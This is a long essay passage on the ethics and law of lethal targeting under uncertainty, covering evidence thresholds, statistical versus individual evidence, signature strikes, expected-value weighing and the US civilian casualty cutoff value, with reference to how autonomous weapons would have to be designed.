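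Someone who would attack a person 60% likely to be a legitimate target, but not one 10% likely to be, must think that high stakes can lower the standard of evidence only so far. The law supports this, since the principle of distinction forbids attacking civilians however great the military advantage. A standard that kept falling as the advantage rose would eventually permit an attack on someone who was almost certainly a civilian. But a standard fixed at 90% would prevent the sentry from firing before the car arrived. The best rule is probably a minimum that no military advantage can lower, and a higher standard whenever attackers have time to look again.

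A standard of evidence that changes with the stakes also creates a practical problem, because the people who want to attack are usually the ones who estimate the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss offer formulae for thinking about uncertainty, but say they are not trying to turn targeting into a mechanical calculation. An autonomous weapon's targeting has to be a mechanical calculation, and its designers must also decide in advance how it will recognise an emergency.

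### Absolute prohibitions and the two skiers

Philosophers call a prohibition like the ban on attacking civilians a constraint, and they call a moral theory absolutist if it holds that nothing can justify breaking certain constraints. An absolutist theory with this constraint forbids attacking someone known to be innocent. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* considers three rules such a theory might follow when a person's innocence is uncertain. It could forbid any act with some chance of breaking the constraint, but that would rule out practically everything, because almost every act has some chance. It could forbid only acts that are certain to break the constraint, but since nothing is quite certain, it would forbid practically nothing. Or it could forbid acts whose chance of breaking the constraint is above some threshold.

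One objection to thresholds is that any particular number is arbitrary. Tarsney illustrates this in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* with the example of a promise. Someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. It would be odd if going to the game were fine with a 27% chance of having promised but forbidden with a 28% chance.

Tarsney thinks he can derive at least one threshold from a principle that almost everybody accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Nobody seems to have a reason to choose the dominated option. He gives the game a value of 20 and painting a value of 5, and ranks keeping a promise above both and breaking one below both. When the promise is as likely as not, the chances of each result are as follows.

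| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting with no promise (5) | 100% | 50% |
| The game with no promise (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, so the person ought to paint. If the chance of having promised drops to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and painting has a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of one half follows from this reasoning, so nobody has to choose it.

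Tarsney admits that a threshold of one half is far too lenient for serious constraints. No judge should sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents the threshold as a minimum, to which absolutists may add stricter principles. In targeting, it would forbid striking a person who is as likely as not to be a civilian, if holding fire would sacrifice only some ordinary advantage. The sentry's case is harder, because holding fire may itself breach a duty to the people behind him.

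A second difficulty is more damaging because it affects every threshold. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) describe two skiers heading down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a rifleman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Under his moral theory, he should kill a skier who is trying to murder the people below, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. He can't tell which kind of skier either one is.

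Suppose the theory requires 0.95 confidence that a skier is guilty, and the rifleman has 0.96 confidence in each, with the two cases independent. Each shot meets the threshold on its own. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so shooting both carries an 8% risk of killing someone innocent when the limit is 5%. Under the theory, he should shoot each skier but must not shoot both.

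He might answer that the theory applies to one shot at a time. Jackson and Smith then suppose that he is skilled enough to hit both skiers with a single bullet. It would be very strange if he were permitted to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

Lee-Stronach proves that this problem arises for any rule that considers only an act's own risk and permits some risks but forbids others. Permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one, so what the rule allows depends on whether the acts are described singly or together. Theories can avoid the problem by comparing the available acts with one another, for example by requiring the option that involves the least serious wrongdoing. A commander following such a theory would ask whether each strike met a standard and whether there was another way to fight that wrongly killed fewer people.

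### Three ways out

Tarsney solves this by counting choices according to what a person can control separately. The rifleman could spare either skier, so he makes two choices even if he carries them out with one bullet, and each choice meets the threshold. The solution fails if the rifleman can only hit both skiers or neither. Shooting is then a single choice with a risk of 8%, which the theory forbids, although the evidence against each man is the same as before. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive and accepts it as a drawback.

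This case is common in war. If two men are in a house, a sniper might be able to shoot them separately, while a pilot can only bomb the house. Under Tarsney's test, the sniper may kill both men but the pilot may not, even if no bystander is near.

The test also treats decision-support systems differently from autonomous weapons, a distinction Tarsney doesn't discuss. An officer who approves six targets, each at 99% confidence, makes six choices, and all six pass a threshold of 0.95. An officer who launches a weapon that will find and attack six targets, and who can't call off any of the attacks, makes a single choice. The chance that all six are fighters is about 94%, so the launch falls short of the threshold. The difference depends on whether the officer can call off individual attacks, which may seem odd. But the ICRC's view is similar in one respect, since it holds that the user must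 be satisfied about every strike at the moment of activation.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that if the constraint exists because of what each person is entitled to object to, the first skier can complain only about the evidence against him, not about how sure the rifleman is about the second skier. Each killing meets the standard its victim is owed, so killing both does too, whether it takes one bullet or two and whether or not the rifleman could have separated the killings. The 8% figure is correct, but it is not the risk to either skier individually.

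This view handles the case of the house better than Tarsney's. It also fits the idea that a right belongs to someone. Its weakness is that nobody, it seems, would have grounds to complain about a large number of mistakes, provided the evidence was good enough each time.

Lazar would drop thresholds such as 0.95 and weigh each reason in proportion to its probability. A 4% chance of killing an innocent person then counts 4% as much against shooting as certainty would. Shooting both skiers doubles both the lives saved and the expected wrong, so if shooting one is justified, shooting both is too.

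One of his arguments against thresholds applies directly to software. Suppose a rule allows people to ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. Whether they may ignore a possibility then depends on how finely they divide it. A classifier might give a 5% chance that a man is a civilian. If its designers replaced "civilian" with ten labels such as farmer, medic and journalist, each might get 0.5%, and the rule would let the system ignore them all. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), a thesis on how absolutists might discount small risks, also treats this dependence on how possibilities are divided as a problem. A rule for weapons should at least require adding up the probabilities of every way of being a civilian before comparing the total with any threshold.

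Tarsney objects that weighing constraints by probability gives up most of what made them constraints. Lazar answers in part that the weights can reflect more than outcomes. He thinks that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely it was, on the killer's information, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them more disrespect. If one army makes 1,000 strikes at 99% confidence and another makes 20 at 50%, each will kill ten civilians by mistake on average, but on Lazar's view the second army wrongs its victims more gravely.

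In a separate paper on risky killing, Lazar denies that his claim is only about how much to blame the soldiers. Readers may find this hard to accept, since the victims die in both cases, but they can still agree with him that the second army acts worse.

### A thousand strikes

With 1,000 strikes at exactly 99% confidence, the chance that every target is a fighter is about 1 in 23,000, if the errors are independent. A commander who approves such a campaign knows, for practical purposes, that it will kill civilians his forces mistook for fighters, though he doesn't know which targets they are.

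One response is to apply the threshold to the whole campaign. To have a 95% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 strikes, an army would need about 99.995% confidence in each. No army has evidence that good, so the rule would forbid any long war, including a defensive one. Whether it was permissible to shoot a particular man would also depend on how many others the army planned to shoot.

Followers of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can say that the campaign is permissible if each strike is, and that the commander foresees ten mistaken killings without intending any of them, much as a country that runs criminal courts foresees some wrongful convictions. This seems right about the individual strikes. But whoever sets the policy has options that a soldier deciding on one strike does not. Raising the standard from 99% to 99.5% would spare about five civilians over the campaign, and a better database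 might reduce the risk of error in hundreds of strikes. The people who design the system therefore have a more demanding duty of precautions than those who approve individual targets.

An individual can also object to a policy on his own account. Imagine a taxi driver whose customers include fighters. A system checks him every week, with a 0.2% chance of wrongly marking him each time. If the checks are independent, he has about a 10% chance of being wrongly marked within a year. Each check might seem harmless, but he bears the risk of all of them, and he may object to that total without adding anyone else's risk to his own.

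The errors may not be independent, either. If a system has learned to treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, the ten people it misidentifies may all have changed phones because they had to flee their homes. The average number of errors is still ten, but displaced people face nearly all the risk.

Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, doubts that a simple expected-value approach is adequate for repeated risky choices, and asks whether past wrongs should affect what someone may do next. In later work he argues that whether to judge a choice on its own or as part of a campaign can depend on whether it is a necessary part of a series that is justified as a whole. A commander can check this during the campaign. If the first 500 strikes have achieved nothing and the series will not produce a victory, the commander can't justify the next strike as part of that series.

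### Ninety-nine prisoners out of a hundred

So far we have considered only how high the probability is. A puzzle about criminal trials suggests that this isn't enough. The legal scholar Charles Nesson introduced it in a slightly different form in 1979. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them attack a guard and one stands aside. A camera records this, but the picture is too blurred to identify the one who stood aside. The prosecutor charges one of the prisoners, and the only evidence offered is that ninety-nine of the hundred took part.

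Suppose 99 of a hundred men took part in a crime, and a court is trying one of the hundred with no other evidence about him. The probability that he took part is 99%. Most people nevertheless think the court must not convict him, although they would accept the word of a witness who was right 95% of the time. If the ratio were enough to convict him, it would be enough to convict all hundred, and the court would be certain to punish one innocent man.

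Thomson (1986) discusses a civil case with a lower probability. A cab caused Mrs Smith's accident, and six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to a company called Red Cab. The probability that one of Red Cab's vehicles was responsible is therefore 0.6, which would be enough if civil courts needed only a balance of probabilities. It still seems wrong to make the company pay on that basis. On Thomson's causal account, evidence is individualised when the fact it supports helps to explain why the evidence exists. If a witness saw a red cab and says so, the cab's colour helps to explain her testimony. Red Cab's share of the cabs is not individualised evidence, because it would have been the same whichever company's cab caused the accident.

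David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. An honest witness would probably not identify a prisoner who stood aside, but the ratio would still incriminate him. They connect sensitivity with incentives, because if courts punished prisoners on the ratio, a man in the yard would face the same punishment whether or not he joined the attack, and so would have no reason to stay out of it.

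Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a conviction requires knowledge, and that nobody can know a particular prisoner is guilty while the possibility that he is the exception remains open. She also thinks that people who judge an individual by facts about a group often have a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception. Intelligence analysts have a similar duty. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* says that analysts who follow their profession's standards should be able to tell a commander what remains uncertain and what else might explain the evidence.

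In a trial, the prisoner is already in custody, the court can wait, and conviction punishes a past act. Soldiers in battle attack to prevent future harm, sometimes within seconds, and they seldom know much for certain. Requiring them to have knowledge in Moss's sense might stop them from defending anyone. The incentive argument, however, applies well to war. If young men in a district expect an air strike whether or not they join an armed group, the threat of strikes gives them no reason not to join.

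### Killing on a pattern

A targeting system can reproduce the prisoners case exactly. If 99% of the people in a trench were fighters, everyone in it would pass a threshold of 0.95 before a sensor had examined any of them. The person who was not a fighter might be a villager whom the fighters had forced to dig.

US officials used the term "signature strikes" for attacks on people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour matched that of militants. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times in 2012 that State Department officials had complained that the criteria for these strikes were lax. For example, men loading a truck with fertiliser might be making bombs, but they might also be farmers.

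These strikes rely on behaviour, which is at least something the person does, so they are not as bad as convicting someone on the ratio. How much better they are depends on the behaviour. Four kinds of evidence about a man give different results on the two tests.

| Evidence | Does his fighting help to explain it? | Would it probably be missing if he were a civilian? |
|---|---|---|
| He is a man of fighting age in an area where most such men fight | No | No |
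| He often changes phones and addresses | Only if he does so to hide | No, if the war has displaced his neighbours too |
| He carries mortar shells to a firing position at night | Yes | Usually, unless someone forced him |
| A camera sees him shoot at soldiers | Yes | Almost always |

Becker and Shane also reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This rule governed how the dead were counted, not who could be attacked. But it would hide mistakes from the people judging the strikes' accuracy, and a system trained on such records would learn that nearly every man killed had been a fighter.

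Even someone who cares only about probability should reject "military-age male" as grounds for attack in most places. Suppose a district has 100 fighters, all of them men of fighting age, and 9,900 civilians, of whom 2,500 are men of fighting age. Learning that someone there is a man of fighting age raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1% to about 4%.

The taxi driver is a harder case. He changes phones, drives at night, visits a house that fighters use and waits outside. A system with enough data might give him a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99, and he would be the one person in a hundred with that score who isn't a fighter. Another year of tracking could raise the score, because he would keep driving the same customers to the same house. On the sensitivity test, these data add very little, because a civilian taxi driver would behave the same way. A different kind of evidence,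 such as whether he ever carries a weapon or stays for the fighting, could distinguish him from a fighter.

Self-defence raises the same issue on a small scale. People sometimes kill someone who only appeared to be attacking them, and courts regard some of these mistakes as reasonable. To explain why, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021) argues that everyone is entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm. Defenders can't wait for certainty, but other people shouldn't have to live in fear of being mistaken for attackers. She suggests that a social norm about what signals an attack divides the risk between them. A man who points a realistic toy gun at someone gives a sign of attack that he could easily have avoided. A young black man whom a nervous stranger finds threatening has given no such sign, and Bolinger argues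 in earlier work against treating a mistake as reasonable because of racial bias.

Bolinger's account explains why a civilian who keeps driving at a checkpoint after clear warnings has less to complain of than one who is killed because he changed his phone. The driver could have known what his conduct would mean to the soldiers, but the man who changed his phone couldn't, since armies keep their target profiles secret. If software learned the pattern from data, even its operators may be unable to describe it. An army could publish the signs it treats as hostile, such as carrying a rifle near a road at night, but fighters would then stop doing those things where a drone could see them. That would be a real military disadvantage, and Bolinger's account doesn't settle how much of it an army must accept. It does suggest that people need some way to show that they aren't fighting.

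### Is all evidence statistical?

Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers the reply that eyewitnesses also make mistakes, so a court that trusts them will convict some innocent people too. The main difference from statistical evidence is that the risk is harder to calculate and so less obvious. He doubts that how openly people take a risk can support a strong moral distinction, although he grants that the intuition for one is hard to give up.

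The reply is even stronger against a machine. When software classifies a man as having fired a rifle, it has compared a flash and a posture with examples from its training data. Its confidence score is a statistic about similar images, just as the score that marks the taxi driver as a militant is a statistic about people with similar lives.

Insisting on individual evidence can also get people killed. Suppose an army can attack based either on patterns that are right 99% of the time or on sightings that are right 90% of the time. In 1,000 strikes, it would wrongly kill about ten people if it followed the patterns and about 100 if it followed the sightings. It would be hard to justify the 90 additional deaths to the victims' families by saying that the army had used a better kind of evidence. An army that refused to act on either would spare all these civilians, but the fighters it left alone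 might kill many more.

This argument shows that individual evidence can't replace accuracy, but not that accuracy is all that matters. Thomson, like Enoch and his colleagues, can agree that every source has some error rate, because their tests concern whether the evidence depends on what this person did. A fallible camera can pass those tests, while the blurred film from the prison yard fails them even though nobody disputes the 99% probability it supports.

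Operators can meet both demands by using statistics to choose whom to watch and attacking only on individual evidence. A score of 0.99 is an excellent reason to keep a drone over the taxi driver's route. If he then picks up a rifle and fires on a convoy, operators have the individual evidence they lacked. Officers can also use group statistics as a reason to hold fire without wronging anyone, as when a low share of fighters in a village makes an officer doubt that someone marked as a target is a fighter.

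Sometimes there is no time to watch, as with the car at the checkpoint. The sentry then has to act on the evidence he has, though that already includes evidence about this driver, who accelerated towards him after a warning. The hardest case is when the pattern is very reliable, the danger is grave and there is no evidence about the person himself. Someone might strike in that case and defend it as a lesser evil.

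### What a machine would have to see

A machine's evidence counts as individual only if it comes from the conduct or status of the person it is about to attack. The clearest example is a sighting of him firing. A uniform can be enough where the law permits attacks on members of armed forces, since he is normally wearing it because he has joined. His age, his street and his resemblance to people in a database are not enough by themselves.

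A single confidence score does not show the difference, because a score of 0.97 could come almost entirely from the base rate or almost entirely from the sight of a rifle. The odds form of Bayes' rule separates the two, so a designer could require the likelihood ratio from observed conduct to meet its own minimum, in addition to the threshold for the final probability. If that minimum were 50, the system could not target the villager in the trench until a sensor recorded something about him that was at least 50 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. In the original district, the mark's ratio of 47.5 would fall just short. Choosing 50 would be another moral decision, but one that someone would have to defend openly.

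Developers can test for sensitivity by filming actors in a village, including a man with a rifle, then filming the same scene with a staff in place of the rifle. If the score stays at 0.97, the system was not responding to the rifle, however accurate it is on ordinary test footage. Developers could also keep the rifle and change the man's clothes, sex or surroundings. A large change in the score would show that the system had relied on things that may have nothing to do with fighting.

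A man seen firing a gun may be shooting at a wolf or celebrating a wedding. Neither is direct participation in hostilities, which requires a connection with the conflict. To tell the difference, a system would need to detect where the bullets went and who was there.

An autonomous weapon would also have to keep track of the person who fired. Suppose a drone films someone firing from a doorway and going inside, and a minute later two men in similar clothes walk out. If one of them fired and nothing distinguishes them, each has a 50% chance of being the gunman. The footage still shows the shooting just as clearly, but it no longer identifies which man fired.

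## Can people's rights be written into an expected-value calculation?

Even an army with good evidence about a man has to decide what a 90% or 99% chance that he is a fighter allows it to do. The threshold formula answers by weighing the gain from hitting a fighter against the harm of killing a civilian. Many people object that this is the wrong kind of comparison when someone's rights are at stake. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

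1. A person who is not liable to attack has a right not to be killed, and ordinary gains to other people do not outweigh it.
2. An expected-value maximiser, meaning a person or machine that always picks the option with the highest expected value, lets a large enough gain outweigh any loss.
3. So a maximiser will sometimes approve killings that wrong their victims.

### Do rights hold out against gains?

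The word "ordinary" matters in the first premise, because few philosophers think rights hold whatever the consequences. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, although the one worker has done nothing to lose his right to live. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Judith Thomson's terms for this. Whoever diverts the trolley infringes the worker's right but does not violate it, because a violation is an infringement that one ought not to commit.

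The premise does rule out killing someone to give many other people small benefits. Suppose that blowing up a roadblock would spare each of 10,000 soldiers an hour's march, but would kill a farmer who lives beside it. If sparing one soldier the march is worth 0.001, the gains add up to 10. If a civilian's death counts as a loss of 9, the explosion has a net value of 1. Yet no soldier could tell the farmer that avoiding an hour's march mattered more than his life. John Rawls and Robert Nozick criticised utilitarianism for ignoring "the separateness of persons" in this way.

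Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and many of them reject the first premise. If killing one innocent person would prevent two such deaths, they see no reason to prefer the outcome with more deaths. Simpson and Müller attribute similar reasoning to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who would justify autonomous weapons if using them led to fewer deaths than using human soldiers.

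Suppose an army could save 20 lives on balance by murdering the enemy general's young daughter, because grief would make him careless. A consequentialist can object that such murders provoke reprisals and that other armies would copy them. But if nobody would ever find out, neither would happen, and the consequentialist has to accept the murder or give up consequentialism. Some accept it, arguing that our revulsion developed for ordinary life, where secret murders that save lives almost never happen.

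More moderate consequentialists treat rights as rules that do good when people follow them firmly. An officer who is allowed to break a rule whenever he thinks the gains are large enough will break it too often, because he is likely to overestimate the gains. These consequentialists deny that the first premise is a basic moral truth, but they may still prefer a weapon with fixed limits to one that decides each strike by a new calculation. The dispute about the premise therefore matters less to weapon designers than one might expect.

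### Does a maximiser let any gain win?

The second premise is true if gains have no upper limit and the loss assigned to a civilian's death is finite, since some gain will then always exceed the loss. But a designer could cap the gains. If no strike may count for more than 10 and a civilian's death counts as a loss of 990, the certainty threshold never falls below 0.99. The cap has to cover the total gain from a strike, or small benefits could add up as they did with the soldiers' march. The cap also makes the system very strict about ordinary targets. A strike on a fighter worth 1 would require a certainty of about 0.999.

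The argument therefore works against a maximiser that puts no cap on gains. Even then, choosing the larger gain does not always wrong someone, because anyone who would divert the trolley thinks that some gains are large enough. The problem is that the calculation keeps only the total, and a total of 10 could come from saving lives or from 10,000 shorter marches.

### Two strikes with the same sum

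Two hypothetical strikes each have an expected toll of 0.1 civilian deaths. In the first, a drone operator sees a man alone in a field who has a 10% chance of being a civilian, and the strike would certainly kill him. In the second, the man is certainly a fighter, but a woman selling fruit nearby has a 10% chance of dying in the blast.

The expected military advantage is equal too. Hitting the certain fighter is worth 1. The man in the field would be worth slightly more if he were a fighter, 10/9, which makes up for the 10% chance that killing him achieves nothing. If a civilian's death has a value of −9, both strikes have an expected value of 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, so a maximiser has no reason to treat them differently.

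The law does treat the two strikes differently. It protects civilians from direct attack, which Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* defines as intentionally aiming at them. The strike in the field is therefore a question of distinction, and enough doubt about who the man is will rule it out. The strike near the fruit seller is a question of proportionality.

US procedure has followed the same division. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists five questions to answer before an attack. The first is whether the attacker can positively identify the target, which the briefing defines as "reasonable certainty" that it is legitimate. The other four are whether civilians are within range, whether another weapon or method would spare them, how many the attack would injure or kill, and whether that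 harm is excessive or needs a higher commander's approval. The process stops if the attacker can't identify the target, but it continues if civilians are within range.

The difference is clearer at higher risks. Suppose one strike targets a man who has a 60% chance of being a civilian and is otherwise a senior commander, while another targets a known senior commander and has a 60% chance of killing a bystander. Both strikes have 0.6 expected civilian deaths. The first would breach the rule of distinction, however valuable the commander, because the target is probably a civilian. The second might still be lawful, because killing a senior commander may justify a 60% risk to one bystander.

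### What the sum leaves out

One explanation for the difference is intention. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The strike near the fruit seller would still have succeeded if she had ducked behind a wall and survived, whereas the strike on the man in the field would have failed if he had survived.

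The doctrine fits this pair imperfectly. An operator who kills a civilian in the field meant to kill that man but did not mean to kill a civilian. Critics of the doctrine, including Thomson, also doubt that an attacker's state of mind can determine whether an act is permissible.

Another consideration is whether the attacker uses someone. Suppose the fighter is hiding, and the operator could draw him out by firing at his neighbour's feet, with a 10% chance of killing her. The expected toll is again 0.1, and the target is certainly a fighter. Many people would find this worse than either original strike, because the plan works only if the neighbour is in danger. Neither civilian's presence helps the attacker in the original pair.

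Who bears the risk also matters. A 10% chance of death for one woman and a 0.1% chance for each of 100 market traders both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but the woman has a much stronger objection. The man in the field has a further complaint if a sensor has taken him for a fighter because of how he looks. He remains at risk wherever he goes, while the fruit seller's risk ends when she goes home.

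A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that it justifies such a sharp legal distinction. The two civilians face the same risk, and the attacker's intended target would be little comfort to either family. The distinction can even favour attackers, since the law may permit a strike that is certain to kill a bystander but forbid one whose target has a 40% chance of being a civilian.

The best reply is practical. Attackers can often resolve doubts about a target by watching for longer, but this won't remove bystanders from a crowded town. An army can therefore meet a strict standard for identifying targets and still fight, but an equally strict standard for avoiding harm to bystanders would stop people from defending themselves against almost any invader who reached a city.

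### Changing the weights

A designer who wants a system to separate the two strikes can try several repairs.

| Rule | Man in the field | Fighter near the fruit seller |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian death costs 9 | Strike (0.1) | Strike (0.1) |
| A civilian death costs 99 | Hold fire (−8.9) | Hold fire (−8.9) |
| A civilian death has infinite cost | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Limits: at most a 5% chance of a mistaken target, and 0.5 bystander deaths per unit of advantage | Hold fire | Strike |
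| Separate costs: 99 for a mistaken target, 9 for a bystander | Hold fire (−8.9) | Strike (0.1) |

Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 reflects how serious it is to kill an innocent person, but it rules out both strikes. Any risk to a bystander above about 1% would then outweigh the gain from hitting an ordinary fighter.

Giving civilian deaths a heavier weight also barely changes the threshold when there are civilian lives on both sides. For the sentry at the checkpoint, the threshold fell to about 10% because the bomber would kill nine people. If a civilian's death has weight *C*, that threshold is *C*/(1 + 10*C*), which is still about 10% when *C* is a million. The weight almost cancels out because it multiplies both the lives saved and the life taken.

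To get a stricter standard, the designer has to count killing someone as worse than failing to save someone. If killing is given a weight of 90 and failing to save keeps its weight of 9, the threshold rises to about 52%. That may be a sensible change, but it rests on a view about what the sentry may do to people, since the death of a driver and the death of a pedestrian are equally bad outcomes.

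If killing a civilian is assigned a value of minus infinity, no gain can justify it. But minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of error rules out a strike as firmly as a 90% chance. The system couldn't choose the safer of two strikes, because both would score minus infinity. If deaths that result from holding fire count as well, holding fire also scores minus infinity and the system has no best option. Simpson and Müller call this familiar difficulty with forbidding all risk the "problem of paralysis".

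### Limits instead of prices

A system can instead maximise military advantage subject to fixed limits. Suppose the chance that the target is a civilian must be no more than 5%, and the expected number of bystanders killed must be no more than 0.5 per unit of advantage. A strike on the man in the field would break the first limit, however much military advantage there would be in killing him if he were a fighter. The strike near the fruit seller is well within both limits. This approach is much closer to the law, because no advantage can make up for a poor identification.

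Limits have weaknesses too. A system that only maximises advantage will ignore any harm the limits permit. It would choose a strike with an advantage of 10 that is expected to kill four civilians over one with an advantage of 9.9 that would kill nobody, because both are within the limits. The duty to minimise civilian harm requires the second strike. Designers would therefore have to keep a penalty for civilian deaths in the calculation as well as applying the limits.

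The result can also depend on how a planner divides up an attack. Suppose one strike is worth 10 and is expected to kill one bystander, while another is worth 1 and is expected to kill two. The second strike far exceeds the limit by itself, but a planner who treats both as a single operation gets three expected deaths for an advantage of 11, which is within the limit. The limit on mistaken targets has the opposite problem, because acceptable risks can combine into an unacceptable one, as they did with the two skiers.

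A limit on total harm also implies a value for each civilian life. If a commander may cause no more than two expected civilian deaths in a week, he will presumably choose the strikes that gain most per expected death until he reaches the limit. If the last of these gains 5 units per expected death, he is acting as though preventing one civilian death were worth about 5 units. In a week with better targets, the figure might be 20. Economists call this figure a shadow price. Officials can set the limit without choosing the figure, which then depends on the targets available.

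### The US casualty limit

The US armed forces used a limit of this kind, the non-combatant casualty value (officially the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value"). Under the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), if a strike's expected casualties exceeded the value, the command had to send the strike to the secretary of defence or the president for review, unless the rules of engagement delegated the decision. Adams (2017) similarly describes the value as the most casualties per strike that a decision-maker has the authority to accept. A former official told BuzzFeed News (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*) that strikes in Syria with higher expected tolls needed approval from higher levels of command. The value therefore limited who could approve a strike rather than prohibiting strikes that exceeded it.

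Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, told the trade publication Defense Daily how the limit began. On 7 October 2001, a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four people were with him and nobody could prove they were fighters. Gersten, who was there, was sure they were bodyguards. A few months later, commanders held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that lawyers couldn't block strikes that stayed below those numbers. If Gersten is right, the limit was designed partly to make strikes easier to approve.

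The number was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also depended on the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander. When he needed a value of 15 for an operation, he phoned General Lloyd Austin, then the head of US Central Command. He says Austin told him every time to do what he thought best.

Such a limit is only as reliable as the casualty estimate officers compare with it. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, analysts multiply the area affected by its population density and by a "casualty factor", the fraction of people there likely to be hurt. The 2015 instruction sets this factor at either 1 or 0.25. If a blast would affect a block of flats where 20 people sleep, a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of five people killed or injured. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by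 nobody could predict, and secondary explosions.

These omissions can be disastrous. On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, and the officer who investigated it concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Marc Garlasco of the Dutch organisation PAX, who once selected targets for the Pentagon, told Defense Daily that the military doesn't check its predicted death tolls against the real ones.

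The limit also does not protect the man in the field, because analysts estimate the harm to people around a target after someone has identified the target as legitimate. If the man is alone, a strike on him would meet even a limit of zero.

The Pentagon dropped the non-combatant casualty cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said it had not been "effective or useful". Some critics thought it had been too strict. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argues that a limit of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and gives groups such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, of the monitoring group Airwars, argues that lower values led to fewer civilian deaths. That is plausible, but commanders may also have used higher values in the hardest urban battles, where more civilians would have died anyway. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty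 Cut-off Value*, rejects the charge that using the value was a war crime, citing the state of mind that the International Criminal Court's statute requires.

Political leaders can change such limits quickly, and an autonomous weapon would apply whatever limits officials had last entered. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force, widened the categories of targets, and in 2025 ended a programme to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians that year, up from two in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). All 153 died in three air strikes in Yemen, where the US fought a major campaign that year, so we can't tell from these figures how much the policy changes mattered.

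### Redefining value

The last repair in the table changes what the calculation counts as bad. If killing a civilian mistaken for a fighter has a badness of 99 and killing a bystander has a badness of 9, a maximiser spares the man in the field and strikes near the fruit seller. Philosophers use the term "consequentialising" for taking a moral theory that includes rights and ranking outcomes so that maximising value gives the same answers as the theory. Defenders such as Douglas Portmore like this approach because it combines ordinary beliefs about rights with the idea that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer.

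Adding rights violations to the list of bad outcomes, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", isn't enough. A weapon that followed this approach would deliberately kill one civilian to stop an enemy unit from murdering two, because one violation is less bad than two. To prevent this, the ranking of outcomes has to be relative to the agent, so that an attacker's own killings count more heavily for that attacker than killings by others do.

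With an autonomous weapon, it is unclear whether the agent is the individual drone or the whole army. A drone programmed to count only its own killings won't kill one civilian to stop another drone in the same army from killing two, but it might if the whole army is treated as the agent. Someone would have to choose between the two before the ranking could be coded.

Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), objects that consequentialism would have no content if every moral theory were a version of it. He argues that some theories can't be converted into consequentialist ones, including those that give different people different aims. Mark Schroeder argues that "good relative to an agent" isn't what anyone ordinarily means by "good". If he is right, consequentialising loses what made maximising value attractive.

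Penalties attached to deaths alone also can't reproduce a fixed 5% limit on the chance of error, because expected value changes in proportion to probability. With any finite penalty for killing a civilian, a valuable enough target would justify a strike with a 50% chance of error. A designer can get round this by attaching an infinite penalty to striking while more than 5% unsure. This doesn't cause paralysis, because attackers know how unsure they are and can avoid the penalty by holding fire.

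The calculation then gives the same results as the limit, but somebody has to choose the 5% figure first. People also had to supply the number for graded liability in the earlier formula. Consequentialising may be a convenient way to program a machine when its makers already know which killings are wrong, but they can't use it to work that out.

### Risk for each person

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons by asking whether an army could justify the weapons to each person they would put at risk, rather than by relying on a total of lives saved.

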